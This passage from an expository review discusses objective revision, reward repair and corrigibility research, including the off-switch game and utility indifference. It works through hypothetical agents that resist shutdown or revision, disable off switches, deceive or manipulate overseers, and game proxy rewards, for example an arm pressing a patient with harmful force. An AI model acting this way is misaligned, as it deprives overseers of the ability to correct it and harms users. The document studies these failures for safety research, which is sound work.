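A half-right choice isn't safe either. If the designer names ad revenue and diversity, the agent may give up all engagement quality to raise ad revenue to 1.41, which lowers true utility to 15.4.

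The person's estimates must be more accurate in some states than in others. Suppose each estimated sensitivity may be too high or too low by a factor of up to k. In the worst case, the person underrates an attribute that belongs in the objective and overrates one that doesn't, each by a factor of k. The ranking is therefore sure to be right only if the true sensitivities differ by a factor of more than k². The table applies this rule, which is not in the paper, to the recommender.

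| State | Ratio of sensitivities | Estimates must be right to within a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 7.0 | 2.6 |
| (3, 3, 6.40, 6.40) | 2.1 | 1.46 |
| (4, 4, 5.83, 5.83) | 1.46 | 1.21 |
| (4.5, 4.5, 5.45, 5.45) | 1.21 | 1.10 |
| (4.9, 4.9, 5.10, 5.10) | 1.04 | 1.02 |

At the start, the person needs only a rough guess of each sensitivity. Near balance, they have to know each one to within 2%, and reviews also have to become more frequent.

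The person can also misjudge the weights of the named attributes by more at the start. In the earlier example with a side-effect limit, a tenfold error in ad revenue's weight lowered true utility, but true utility would still have risen if the error had been less than sevenfold. Seven is the ratio of the two sensitivities at (1, 1, 7, 7), so this margin also shrinks as the state approaches balance.

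People can recover from such mistakes if they recognise a fall in true utility when they see one. An agent that moves at 0.1 an hour needs about 14 hours to get from (1, 1, 7, 7) to (0, 0, 7.07, 7.07). A designer who reviews it daily would find the loss complete, but could then name the neglected pair and have the agent rebuild it. (People's mistakes might also give a capable agent a reason not to defer to them, but the agent in this model follows any objective it receives.)

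### An attribute the person can't see

Recovery is much harder when the designer cannot see the loss. Suppose the platform is at (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible state, and the designer cannot observe well-being. The objective covers ad revenue and engagement quality, and the agent increases both by reducing only well-being, until the platform reaches (6.12, 6.12, 5, 0). The total of the three visible attributes rises from 15 to 17.2, while true utility falls from 20 to 17.2.

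A designer who waits for a visible loss before halting the agent will never halt it, because the visible gains shrink but never become losses. Losing the last unit of well-being adds only 0.08 to the visible total and lowers true utility by 0.92. Progress also slows when an agent is approaching a good state, so the designer can't distinguish the two cases by the slowdown alone.

Revising the objective doesn't solve this, because a person who keeps revising until the visible total stops rising is pursuing that total, which is a fixed and incomplete objective. Person and agent together then behave like the unsupervised agent in Theorem 2. In the exponential example, if the person sees three of the four attributes and the hidden one can fall to −10, the visible total rises from 0 to 0.86 and true utility ends at −9.1, as it did without reviews. If the hidden attribute can fall to −100, true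 utility ends at −99.1, but the visible record is almost identical.

A designer could use the resource constraint to infer changes in a hidden attribute. At (5, 5, 5, 5), the squares of the visible attributes sum to 75, and at the end they sum to 100. A designer who knew the constraint, and knew that the platform was using all of its resource, could work out that well-being had fallen from 5 to 0. With two hidden attributes, the same calculation would give only their combined use of the resource. Nobody knows a real platform's constraint this precisely, but the general pattern may still be useful. If a system has no slack and every visible attribute improves at once, a hidden one is probably getting worse.

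A side-effect limit gives better protection if the agent can measure what the person can't. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), an agent that holds well-being at 7 can balance the other three attributes under the person's successive objectives. It reaches (4.12, 4.12, 4.12, 7), where true utility is 19.4. The person doesn't need to know the level of well-being, only that it hasn't changed. If neither of them can measure it, the agent can't hold it steady.

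The person can see some attributes only after a delay. A platform might learn about well-being from a monthly survey while seeing ad revenue every minute. In 30 days, the slow agent can travel 72 units, five times the greatest distance between any two feasible states. The longest safe review interval for that agent at (1, 1, 7, 7) was 85 hours. Hourly reviews of ad revenue don't make up for the delay in seeing well-being, because a review counts only for the attributes it covers.

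### When the agent changes what people want

The results on revision also assume that the person's utility function stays the same whatever the agent does. A recommender system may break this assumption, since what people watch and read may change what they want.

Suppose the designer estimates true utility by asking users, who at first give each of the four attributes a weight of 1. The agent takes the platform to (7, 7, 1, 1), which these users would have valued at 16. But by then they have got used to the new feed, and perhaps have come to enjoy the advertising. They give ad revenue and engagement quality a weight of 1.75 each, and the other two attributes 0.25 each. With these weights, they value the same platform at 25, although the best feasible state was worth only 20 under their original weights.

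The new weights also make all four sensitivities equal, at 0.125. A designer who followed the revision scheme would conclude that the platform had reached its best possible state and halt the agent. If the agent's objective were reported satisfaction, it could gain those 9 points by changing the users instead of the platform.

The model doesn't determine which weights should count. Judging everything by the original weights would protect users from an agent that teaches them to accept a poor feed, but it would also overrule people who have learned something, like Hadfield-Menell's coffee drinker, who finds out what they like by trying several kinds. As a precaution, the designer could record the original weights and calculate the value under both the original and current weights at each review. The designer could see from a gap such as 16 against 25 that the users had changed as well as the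 platform, and someone could then look into why.

### Comparing runs instead of stating values

People who can't write down their utility function may still recognise which of two outcomes they prefer. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use this ability in a revision method called Preference-Based Reward Repair. The person writes an imperfect proxy reward function, and the method corrects it over several rounds.

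1. It trains a policy on the current reward function.
2. It runs this policy and a reference policy, which might imitate a few expert demonstrations or follow an existing rule of thumb.
3. The person compares pairs of runs, one from each policy, and picks the better run in each pair.
4. The method fits a correction to all the comparisons so far and adds it to the original proxy.

The repaired reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a is

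r̂(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′),

where the correction g is a neural network. Fitting it requires an assumption about how people choose. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of two runs, the person prefers run 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)). They are right 73% of the time when the runs differ by 1, and 95% of the time when they differ by 3.

The method then minimises a loss with three parts, L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻:

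- L_pref is small when the repaired reward predicts the person's choices well.
- L⁺ covers the pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly. It averages g² over both runs, which discourages any correction to them.
- L⁻ covers the pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly. It penalises g² only for the run the person preferred, so the cheapest way to fix the ranking is to lower the reward of the worse run.

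The last part reflects the argument by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues that most known proxy failures come from rewards that are too generous to some behaviour, and that correcting a few of these may be enough. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so that evidence can outweigh this view.

In a small example, an agent has to choose one of four options. Its proxy ranks option 1 highest and option 4 second, although option 4 is actually the best. The reference policy always takes option 3, which is better than option 1. The person compares options 1 and 3 and prefers 3, so the correction lowers the reward for option 1 and the agent switches to option 4. This method needs only one comparison, whereas someone comparing random pairs from n options would need n/2 comparisons on average before option 1 came up.

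The method can also get stuck. In another version of the example, the agent's new choice is better than option 3 but isn't the best available. The person confirms that it is better than the reference, but the proxy already ranks the two that way, so the correction doesn't change.

### What the comparisons guarantee

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove two kinds of guarantee, and they need quite different assumptions.

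The regret bound limits the total shortfall, over T rounds, of the policies the method runs compared with the best possible policy. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this total grows no faster than √T. The bound on the average shortfall per round therefore falls in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

To achieve this, the method must explore more widely than in the steps above. It tracks every policy that could still be the best, given the comparisons so far. When comparing the current policy with the reference would give too little information, it compares the two remaining candidates whose difference is most uncertain. A parameter C₁, which is at least 1, sets how readily it switches to such pairs. The proof assumes that a run's total reward is a linear function of features known in advance, that the person chooses according to the probability formula, and that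 the features and their weights stay within known limits.

In their main experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set C₁ to 0, so the method always compares its policy with the reference. Tracking all the candidates would be intractable in tasks of that size. The regret bound doesn't cover this version, and no bound of the same form could in general. The method runs the reference policy in every round, so if that policy is worse than the best one, each round adds the same shortfall and the total regret grows in proportion to T.

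The paper tests the bound in three tiny environments with 729 possible policies each. Over the second half of 50,000 rounds, regret grew more slowly than √T. But the tests used a margin of uncertainty far smaller than the theorem's, because with the theorem's value the method would not have ruled out any policy in a feasible number of rounds. The bound is therefore better evidence about the long-run trend than about how many comparisons a person would have to make.

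Theorem 4.3 does apply when C₁ is 0. Under this theorem, if training produces the same policy in two successive rounds, that policy is at least as good as the reference. The theorem assumes that the person judges each run by its regret, which is how far its choices fell short of the best available ones, so a lucky outcome earns no credit. It also assumes that the person never makes a mistake and compares every run that one policy can produce with every run that the other can. Finally, the repaired reward must agree with all these comparisons, and the two penalties must fade to zero.

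A policy that is optimal for the repaired reward makes no bad choices under that reward, so each of its runs scores at least as high under it as any reference run. The repaired reward orders every such pair as the person does. Each run of the policy is therefore truly at least as good as any reference run, and the same holds for their averages.

This gives the person a floor, much as never starting the recommender preserved its original level. The floor's usefulness depends on the reference policy, since a hospital's current treatment protocol might set a worthwhile floor but a random policy sets a very poor one. The theorem also does not establish whether the policy ever stops changing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say this result covers their experiments, but the answers in those experiments contain random errors and depend on total reward instead of regret.

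### Results on four simulated tasks

The experiments used four tasks from an earlier benchmark, each with a proxy that is known to fail.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | What the agent does | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic restrictions | omits the political cost of lockdowns | keeps strict lockdowns even when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Insulin for a diabetic patient | puts the cost of treatment first | saves money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
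| Motorway traffic | rewards average speed | uses self-driving cars to block the slip road | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | counts tomatoes as watered when the agent stands on a sprinkler square | goes to the sprinkler and stays there | 361 |

The pandemic task is the closest to the attribute model, because its proxy leaves out one thing that the person cares about.

A program answered each comparison in place of a person, choosing at random using the probability formula and the true reward for the run. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that asking experts for so many judgements would have cost too much. At a minute per comparison, one round of the pandemic task would take a person about 104 hours.

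In every task, the method found a policy better than the reference. Across nine random seeds, it significantly outperformed each alternative in at least one round of every task except traffic, where learning a reward from comparisons alone worked about as well after two rounds. No alternative significantly outperformed it in any task once the comparisons had begun.

The tomato task shows why the alternatives performed poorly. After 1,800 comparisons, a reward learned from scratch favoured entering any square with a tomato, although only the first visit waters the plant, and the agent settled on one square. Another method corrected the proxy by comparing the agent's own runs with each other. All of those runs headed for the sprinkler, and the better ones watered a few tomatoes on the way, so the correction reinforced going to that corner of the grid and the agent never explored the rest. Comparing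 the agent's runs with those of a reference policy avoids this, but only if the loss includes the two penalties. When the researchers removed them, the correction raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did, and the agent copied it.

The quality of the reference policy mattered surprisingly little. Replacing it with a randomly initialised one left the results largely unchanged, even though Theorem 4.3 guarantees almost nothing in that case. But replacing the proxy with a random reward function kept the method from getting close to the best performance in the tomato task, so the person's first attempt at an objective seems to carry much of the information, despite its flaws. The person's accuracy also matters. Performance in the same task dropped when the researchers made the simulated person noisier, so that someone who had judged a pair correctly 90% of the time now did so only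 75%.

When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than during the repair, the traffic and pandemic policies stayed as good or improved, but true performance in the insulin task eventually declined. They advise training a new policy for no longer than in the repair rounds. A plausible explanation is that people can correct only behaviour they have seen, and longer training leads the agent to behaviour that never came up in a comparison. If so, a repaired reward resembles the revised objective in Theorem 3, which is reliable only near the state for which the person chose it.

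A person can compare runs without knowing their utility function, but comparing runs doesn't reveal an attribute that is hidden from them. Suppose the designer compares a run that ends at (5, 5, 5, 5) with one that ends at (6.12, 6.12, 5, 0), and judges each by its final state. According to the probability formula, someone who sees all four attributes prefers the first run 94% of the time, while someone who can't see well-being prefers the second 90% of the time. More comparisons from the second person would only increase the method's confidence in the wrong correction. The experiments don't test this problem because the simulated person always judged by the full true reward.

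### Letting a language model do the revising

Designers often write a reward by hand, train a policy on it, watch what the policy does and edit the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes and edits the reward instead. In one round of a system called Eureka, the model wrote eight reward functions for a robot arm that had to press a button. Eureka trained a policy on each for a million simulated steps. The best policy succeeded in 89% of its tests and the worst in none. Eureka kept the best reward and prompted the model to improve it, using figures on how each part of it had changed during training.

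As with the boat-racing agent, all this happens between training runs, so the reward that produced complete failure wasted only some computing time. Preference-Based Reward Repair also starts afresh, training each new policy from the reference policy or, in the tomato task, from random settings. Developers who refresh a language model's reward model between training runs have the same advantage. But a recommender's designer who names the wrong pair at (1, 1, 7, 7) has to repair a platform at (0, 0, 7.07, 7.07) with real users on it. Experiments that revise the objective between training runs can therefore show whether a person or a model finds a better objective, but not how much harm the worse ones would have done in use. The regret bound comes closer to measuring that harm, since it counts the shortfall of every policy that the method runs.

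The benchmark's developers tested six published systems on 21 simulated robotics tasks. Most searches ran for five rounds and trained 40 policies. REvolve, which maintains several populations of reward functions and recombines them, did best in three of the four task groups, and no other system consistently beat the rest.

Later rounds brought less and less improvement. The developers suggest this is because most of the reward functions are weighted sums, and after the first round the language model mainly adjusts the weights. With a budget of 16 reward functions for Eureka, results on seven of ten robot-arm tasks were about the same whether the model wrote all 16 at once or revised a single one repeatedly. On the other three, writing them all at once gave the worst result. So feedback between rounds mattered mostly where the first attempts had not already solved the task.

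Revision didn't bring the rewards closer to those the benchmark's designers had written. The developers measured the distance between the two for four systems on ten tasks. Between the first and last rounds, it fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations and rose significantly in ten. Closeness was also almost unrelated to how well the policy performed. This isn't a defect under the attribute model, where the person's successive objectives don't approach true utility either, but are each useful for a particular stage. But someone who gives the final reward from such a search to a stronger agent shouldn't assume that it describes what they want.

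The developers also tested 30 individual design choices across nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that scored highest on its own reward during training;
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback;
- judging each reward function by task success;
- showing the model the last four turns of its earlier work.

Three of these four change the information that guides the revision. Elaborate search procedures generally made no clear difference.

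Judging by task success requires someone who can measure it. Most of the systems assume this is possible, since they choose among rewards using the benchmark's own score or reward. One exception is RDA, which shows frames from a video of the policy to a model that can interpret images. The developers improved RDA with a few simple changes and called the result ERA-U. It outperformed every published system except REvolve by the benchmark's own score, although its searches did not use that score. The score did influence ERA-U's design, because the developers had chosen its settings by task success on four of the tasks, but ERA-U kept its rank when they left those four out.

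### What reviewers can judge from video

Two of the researchers then watched 257 video clips and rated how fully each policy had completed its task, without knowing which system had produced it. The table shows how closely their ratings followed the benchmark scores. Both use a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
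| Gym MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax (robot care for a patient) | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two lowest correlations have opposite explanations. In Assistax, the raters were too generous. They saw an arm reach the patient and hold a plausible position, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched its target, and video doesn't show contact force. One policy for scratching an itch scored well on the benchmark's reward while pressing on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Like well-being in the recommender, force is something the person cares about but can't see.

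HumanoidBench scored some unnatural behaviour too highly. Nine of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the reward needed for success, and the raters found all nine unnatural. To check that this wasn't a quirk of training, the researchers wrote two policies by hand that earned a comparable reward by hopping backwards or rocking on the spot. A low correlation between scores and ratings on these tasks is therefore better evidence of a flawed score than of poor judgement by the raters.

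The study is small, and both raters helped write the paper. The uncertainty interval for Assistax runs from 0 to 0.76, and HumanoidBench contributes only two tasks. The raters agreed well on completion (correlation 0.83) but less well on whether the behaviour looked natural (0.54). People who disagree about what looks natural would also give conflicting instructions to a revision scheme.

Better information can remove some of these errors. The researchers found that certain camera angles hid the outcome from the model judging the clips, so they rendered those clips again. They recommend giving such judges any measurements the task depends on, such as speed. Asking reviewers to flag cases they feel unsure about may be less useful. The two people's low-confidence ratings were no further from the benchmark score than their medium-confidence ones, although the differences were too uncertain to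 support a firm rule.

The model's accuracy also depended on how good the policy was. The human ratings were off by about 0.23 on average at every level of performance. The model's ratings were about as accurate for poor policies, but their average error almost doubled, to about 0.42, for the best policies. In the recommender, the person can misjudge sensitivities by a factor of 2.6 at the start and still tell a gain from a loss, but by only 2% close to the best state. If a reviewer becomes less accurate as the agent improves, the person has good reason to halt the agent well before that state, while they can still tell the difference.

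## Whether the agent leaves the person able to intervene

A person who knows when to intervene still needs the agent to comply. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge this, but the agent in their protocol never plans for later revisions and so has no reason to hinder them. An agent that plans past the next review could foresee the intervention, work out how it would affect the current objective, and try to prevent it.

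### What the agent stands to lose

Suppose the recommender has reached (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible state, while maximising ad revenue plus engagement quality. The table shows where each choice at the next review would lead if the person never intervened again.

| The person's choice | Final state | Current proxy objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the objective | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |
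| Give ad revenue double weight | (8.94, 4.47, 0, 0) | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| Halt | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Name diversity and well-being instead | (0, 0, 7.07, 7.07) | 0.0 | 14.1 |

An agent that judged these outcomes by its current objective would give up as much as 4.1 points to avoid the halt and as much as 14.1 to avoid the last revision, because a halt only prevents further gains, while a revision can make the agent undo the gains it has already made. It would give up very little to avoid the change of weights. If it expected a halt, it could gain 3.4 points by persuading the designer to adjust the weights instead, and the designer would lose 6.6.

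An agent that reliably obeys the off signal might still resist having its objective revised. It has to keep running to prevent a halt, perhaps by disabling the switch, but to prevent a revision it may only need to convince the person that nothing is wrong or pretend that it has adopted the new objective.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that an agent may know its designers meant to give it another objective and still judge the change by the objective it has. The paper calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction. A corrigible agent must not deceive or manipulate the people correcting it, it should repair a broken off switch or at least report it, and any new agents it creates must be corrigible too.

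Researchers disagree about how common these incentives are. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) reviews a theorem by Turner and colleagues that under certain symmetries most reward functions favour keeping options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. The philosopher Gallow replies that randomly chosen goals produce only biases, and that we shouldn't give better than even odds that an agent will act to preserve itself. Clark answers that an early shutdown hinders a goal that takes time to achieve, whatever most goals are like. The recommender's table supports Clark's answer, since it depends only on the recommender's objective. It doesn't show that the agent has any way to resist, or that resisting would lose it less than 4.1 points.

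### The off-switch game

An agent might instead have a reason to want the person's intervention. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that aims to maximise the person's true utility but is unsure what that is. The agent is considering a single action. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the agent off.

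Suppose the agent believes the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the person knows the action's value and judges perfectly, waiting for their decision yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because they allow the action if it is good and switch the agent off if it is bad. The agent therefore expects to gain 4 more by leaving its off switch alone and waiting than by acting at once, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

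Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. They compare this to the decision-theory result that free information never has negative expected value. The agent learns from the person's decision whether the action is worth taking.

This works only because the decision depends on the action's value. If the switch went off at random half the time, waiting would yield 1 and the agent would do better to act.

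Real people are somewhere in between. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e,

so the agent prefers to act once e exceeds 0.4. More generally, an agent that thinks the action is good with probability p, where p is at least a half, prefers to wait as long as e is below 1 − p. In other words, it defers while it considers the person less likely to be wrong than itself.

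An agent that is certain its action is good (p = 1) is indifferent between acting and waiting for the person's decision if the person never makes mistakes. If the person might make a mistake, the agent prefers to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

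The agent in the revision scheme is certain in this sense, because it takes its proxy objective as given. Better judgement from the person doesn't help, and may make things worse. Halting at (5, 5, 5, 5) is the best decision the designer can make, but by the agent's objective it is a mistake that loses 4.1. If such an agent planned ahead, it would regard a person who always judged correctly by true utility as unreliable.

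When the agent's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

π is the probability that the person allows an action of a given value, π′ is how fast that probability rises with the value, and C is the event that the person overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the person responding to the action's value, and the second is the value that would be lost if the person overruled the agent at random. With a perfect judge and a mean of 2, Δ is about 3.07 if σ is 10 but only 0.008 if σ is 1. A confident agent gains almost nothing from waiting, so a small loss from the delay or a slight doubt about the person can make waiting the worse choice.

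Too much uncertainty makes an agent less useful, so designers can't solve this by making it as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated an agent that receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants. The agent was most valuable to the customer when it was as uncertain as the signal justified. Exaggerating its uncertainty made it more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grew with the number of possible actions.

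### Wrong beliefs and fallible people

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), "Nature" draws the action's value from probabilities that both players know. A real agent's probabilities come from its design and training and may be wrong. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) summarises an objection Carey raised in 2018, that an agent with inaccurate prior beliefs may ignore the instructions meant to correct its errors.

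This can happen in the example above if the agent believes the action is good 99% of the time, but it is good only 60% of the time. Because the person errs in 5% of cases, the agent thinks it is the better judge and acts, which yields 2 on average when waiting would have yielded 5.5. If the agent gave harm a probability of zero, no decision by the person could change that estimate.

The agent can also be uncertain about the wrong thing. In an example from Soares and colleagues, designers tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent is unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it is willing to learn which. But it would resist being switched off to stop it drugging people, because its uncertainty doesn't extend to whether satisfaction is the right goal.

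Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend that designers represent the agent's uncertainty accurately. This answers the objection in principle, but designers would need to know how wrong their specification might be. They also concede that in their game the person is the only source of information about the objective. If there were another source, the agent might disable its switch, learn the action's value from that source, and then decide for itself. If that source gave perfect information, the agent would get 6, compared with 6 − 10e from waiting.

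Asking may also take up the person's time. If the person judges perfectly and each request takes time worth c to them, waiting yields 6 − c, and the agent stops asking once c exceeds 4.

Another objection is that an agent sometimes ought to disobey. According to Carey and Everitt, Milli and colleagues found in 2017 that an agent of this kind may ignore a person who is not fully rational. This isn't obviously a fault. If the person decides by tossing a coin, obedience yields 1 and acting yields 2, so insisting on obedience makes the person worse off.

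But the agent has to estimate how reliable the person is, and one kind of mistake can be worse than the other. In this example, if the person's judgement is somewhere between perfect and no better than chance, the agent loses at most 1 by deferring when it should have acted, but up to 4 by acting when it should have deferred. An agent that can't tell how good the person's judgement is therefore has more reason to defer. It would have more reason to act if it had strong independent evidence that the action was good.

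### When the agent knows something the person doesn't

Even a perfectly rational person can make poor decisions if they lack information. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025), the agent and the person want the same outcome, but each sees only part of the situation. Although the person makes the best use of what they know, the agent may do better by sometimes bypassing the off switch.

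In the File Deletion Game, an agent writes code to delete some of a user's files. The user knows whether their operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the agent knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows what running the code is worth in each case; not running it is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
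| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks first, a user with version 1.0 refuses because they expect an average of −1 from running the code, while a user with version 2.0 agrees because they expect +2. The average across the four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The agent does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The legacy cases then yield 3 and −1. In the modern cases, the user with version 1.0 refuses and the user with version 2.0 agrees, yielding 0 and 5. The average is 7/4, the highest any pair of strategies can achieve if the agent and the user can't communicate.

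If the agent could tell the user which type of code it had written, it could always ask, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is among the best strategies when the agent can communicate everything it has observed. The same is true when the person already knows everything relevant that the agent knows.

However, giving the user more information can make the agent ask less often if the user still doesn't know everything. In another version of the game, the operating system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 and the code is of type A or B. When the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the agent's best strategy is always to ask, which yields a payoff of 1. When the user sees the whole number, the agent should run type A without asking, which yields 4/3, while always asking would yield only 7/6. The full number lets the user make finer decisions about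 type B, and the agent helps by asking only when the code is of that type. Giving the agent less information, or letting it send a few more messages, can also reduce how often it asks.

The strategies in these results maximise the payoff the two players share, but they are still a concern because, as Garber and colleagues argue, a payoff function may not capture everything the person cares about. If users also care about having a say in what runs on their computers, the payoff of 7/4 overstates what they get. In the revision scheme, the payoff function is certain to be incomplete, because any objective the person gives the agent omits something.

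Another result is that giving more information to a person who doesn't consider what the agent's waiting reveals can lower the payoff, so an agent trying to help them may have an incentive to keep them less informed. The person, who may already be unable to see some attributes, would then have to revise the objective using a record the agent had selected.

### Making the agent indifferent

A simple design that doesn't rely on the agent's uncertainty is to penalise the agent for deceiving people or blocking the switch. Soares and colleagues object that this leaves the incentive to do these things in place and rewards the agent for finding tricks that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. A good design would remove the incentive.

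*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) begins with a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it defects. A capable AI would try to gain control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong asks what would change if the AI didn't care whether the explosives went off.

Soares and colleagues develop the idea in a small model. The agent takes an action, the person may press a shutdown button, and the agent takes a second action. It has one utility function for normal operation and another that rewards shutting down. To use invented numbers, if normal operation is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 4, it will try to keep the button from being pressed. If shutdown is worth 16 instead, it will try to get itself shut down, perhaps by frightening people into pressing the button.

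Indifference requires a correction that makes the two cases equal. After the first action a, the agent receives a bonus for being shut down of

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a],

where U_N is the utility of normal operation and U_S that of shutdown. In the example, the bonus is 10 − 4 = 6. If the agent has a stroke of luck that makes normal operation worth 50, the bonus rises to 46 and the agent remains indifferent. The bonus is a buy-out of the kind Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggested, except that the designer builds it into the agent's utility function.

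The idea applies to revision too. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes a switch that changes an AI from one utility function to another. The AI should want to preserve the switch without wanting to prevent or cause its use.

With the correction in place, the agent never gives up anything to change the probability that the button is pressed. But Soares and colleagues show that the correction has two serious faults.

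The agent also won't give up any value to ensure that shutdown works. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. If the software makes the machines respond to the stop signal, normal operation is worth 10 and shutdown 4. Leaving out the stop feature saves a little effort, so normal operation is worth 10.01, but a shutdown with the machines still running is worth −1,000. The agent leaves the feature out because the bonus rises to 1,010.01 and fully offsets the loss, so only the gain of 0.01 affects its choice.

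The agent also behaves as if the button will never be pressed, which can lead it to "manage the news". Suppose it gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. But the agent can build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10, and the agent builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might instead commit to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press it.

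According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version avoids the first fault but still makes the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles. They suspected that some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix this second problem. Causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt attribute to Taylor (2016), takes this approach. The agent evaluates each plan twice, once as if someone had set the button to "not pressed" and once as if someone had set it to "pressed", and adds the results. Setting the button this way doesn't affect the coin, so the arm gains nothing. The loss of 1,000 now counts in full, so the machines get their stop signal.

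This agent still has no reason to give the person the information they need to decide well. It is indifferent to the decision, so it gains nothing by lying or by volunteering bad news.

Revision raises a further problem because the agent might influence which new objective it receives. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) presents a full solution for agents that hold probabilities over possible utility functions, but he notes that nobody yet knows how to build general agents with the features it requires.

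### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt start from the outcome they want and ask what the agent and the person must do to achieve it. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep a user talking for as long as possible. It might manipulate the user into staying, or open a new window after the user has asked it to stop. They call a policy shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- obedience: the agent is certain to shut down, along with any agents it has created, whenever the person requests it;
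- vigilance: the agent ensures that the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, continuing has a lower expected utility than stopping;
- caution: the expected utility of shutting down is never below a neutral level, which they set at zero.

If the person is vigilant and the agent is obedient and cautious, the agent's policy provably has an expected utility of at least zero for the person. A vigilant person requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and an obedient agent complies. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The policy therefore does at least as well as shutting down, and caution guarantees that shutting down has an expected utility of at least zero.

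An agent that isn't cautious could obey every request and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, like the recommender whose removal lowers true utility by 5. If the neutral level is the platform's original 16, that agent isn't cautious, and even a perfectly vigilant designer can end up worse off than at the start.

An agent is non-obstructive if, after a change in the person's preferences and instructions, the person would still do at least as well as if the agent shut down. In a second theorem, Carey and Everitt prove that this holds for every change that preserves vigilance if and only if the agent is obedient and ensures vigilance. An agent can correctly work out when to stop and still be obstructive. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user says, but always stops when stopping would be better for the user. If the user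 came to want only obedience, this chatbot would give them −1, whereas shutting down would give them 0.

The main gap in the revision scheme is that the guarantee covers only the instruction to shut down. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that the agent could still influence the person's preferences and other instructions, as long as the overall result was good enough. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. Similarly, a recommender could steer every revision towards an objective that benefits the designer slightly, and a vigilant designer would have no reason to halt it.

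Vigilance is also very demanding, because the agent must ensure it with certainty and its definition depends on the person's true utility. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises any given reward subject to the three conditions, but note that someone who could state their true utility exactly would have little need for the algorithm. They suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits and side-effect penalties that make shutdown less harmful. It is still not known how close an approximation must be to keep the person safe.

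### Ranking obedience above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2026) claims to give the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game. He first proves that no single reward that an agent maximises can satisfy all the demands of Soares and colleagues across a class of environments. In these environments, the agent can tamper with its reward to fix it at a high value, and some catastrophic states earn a positive reward.

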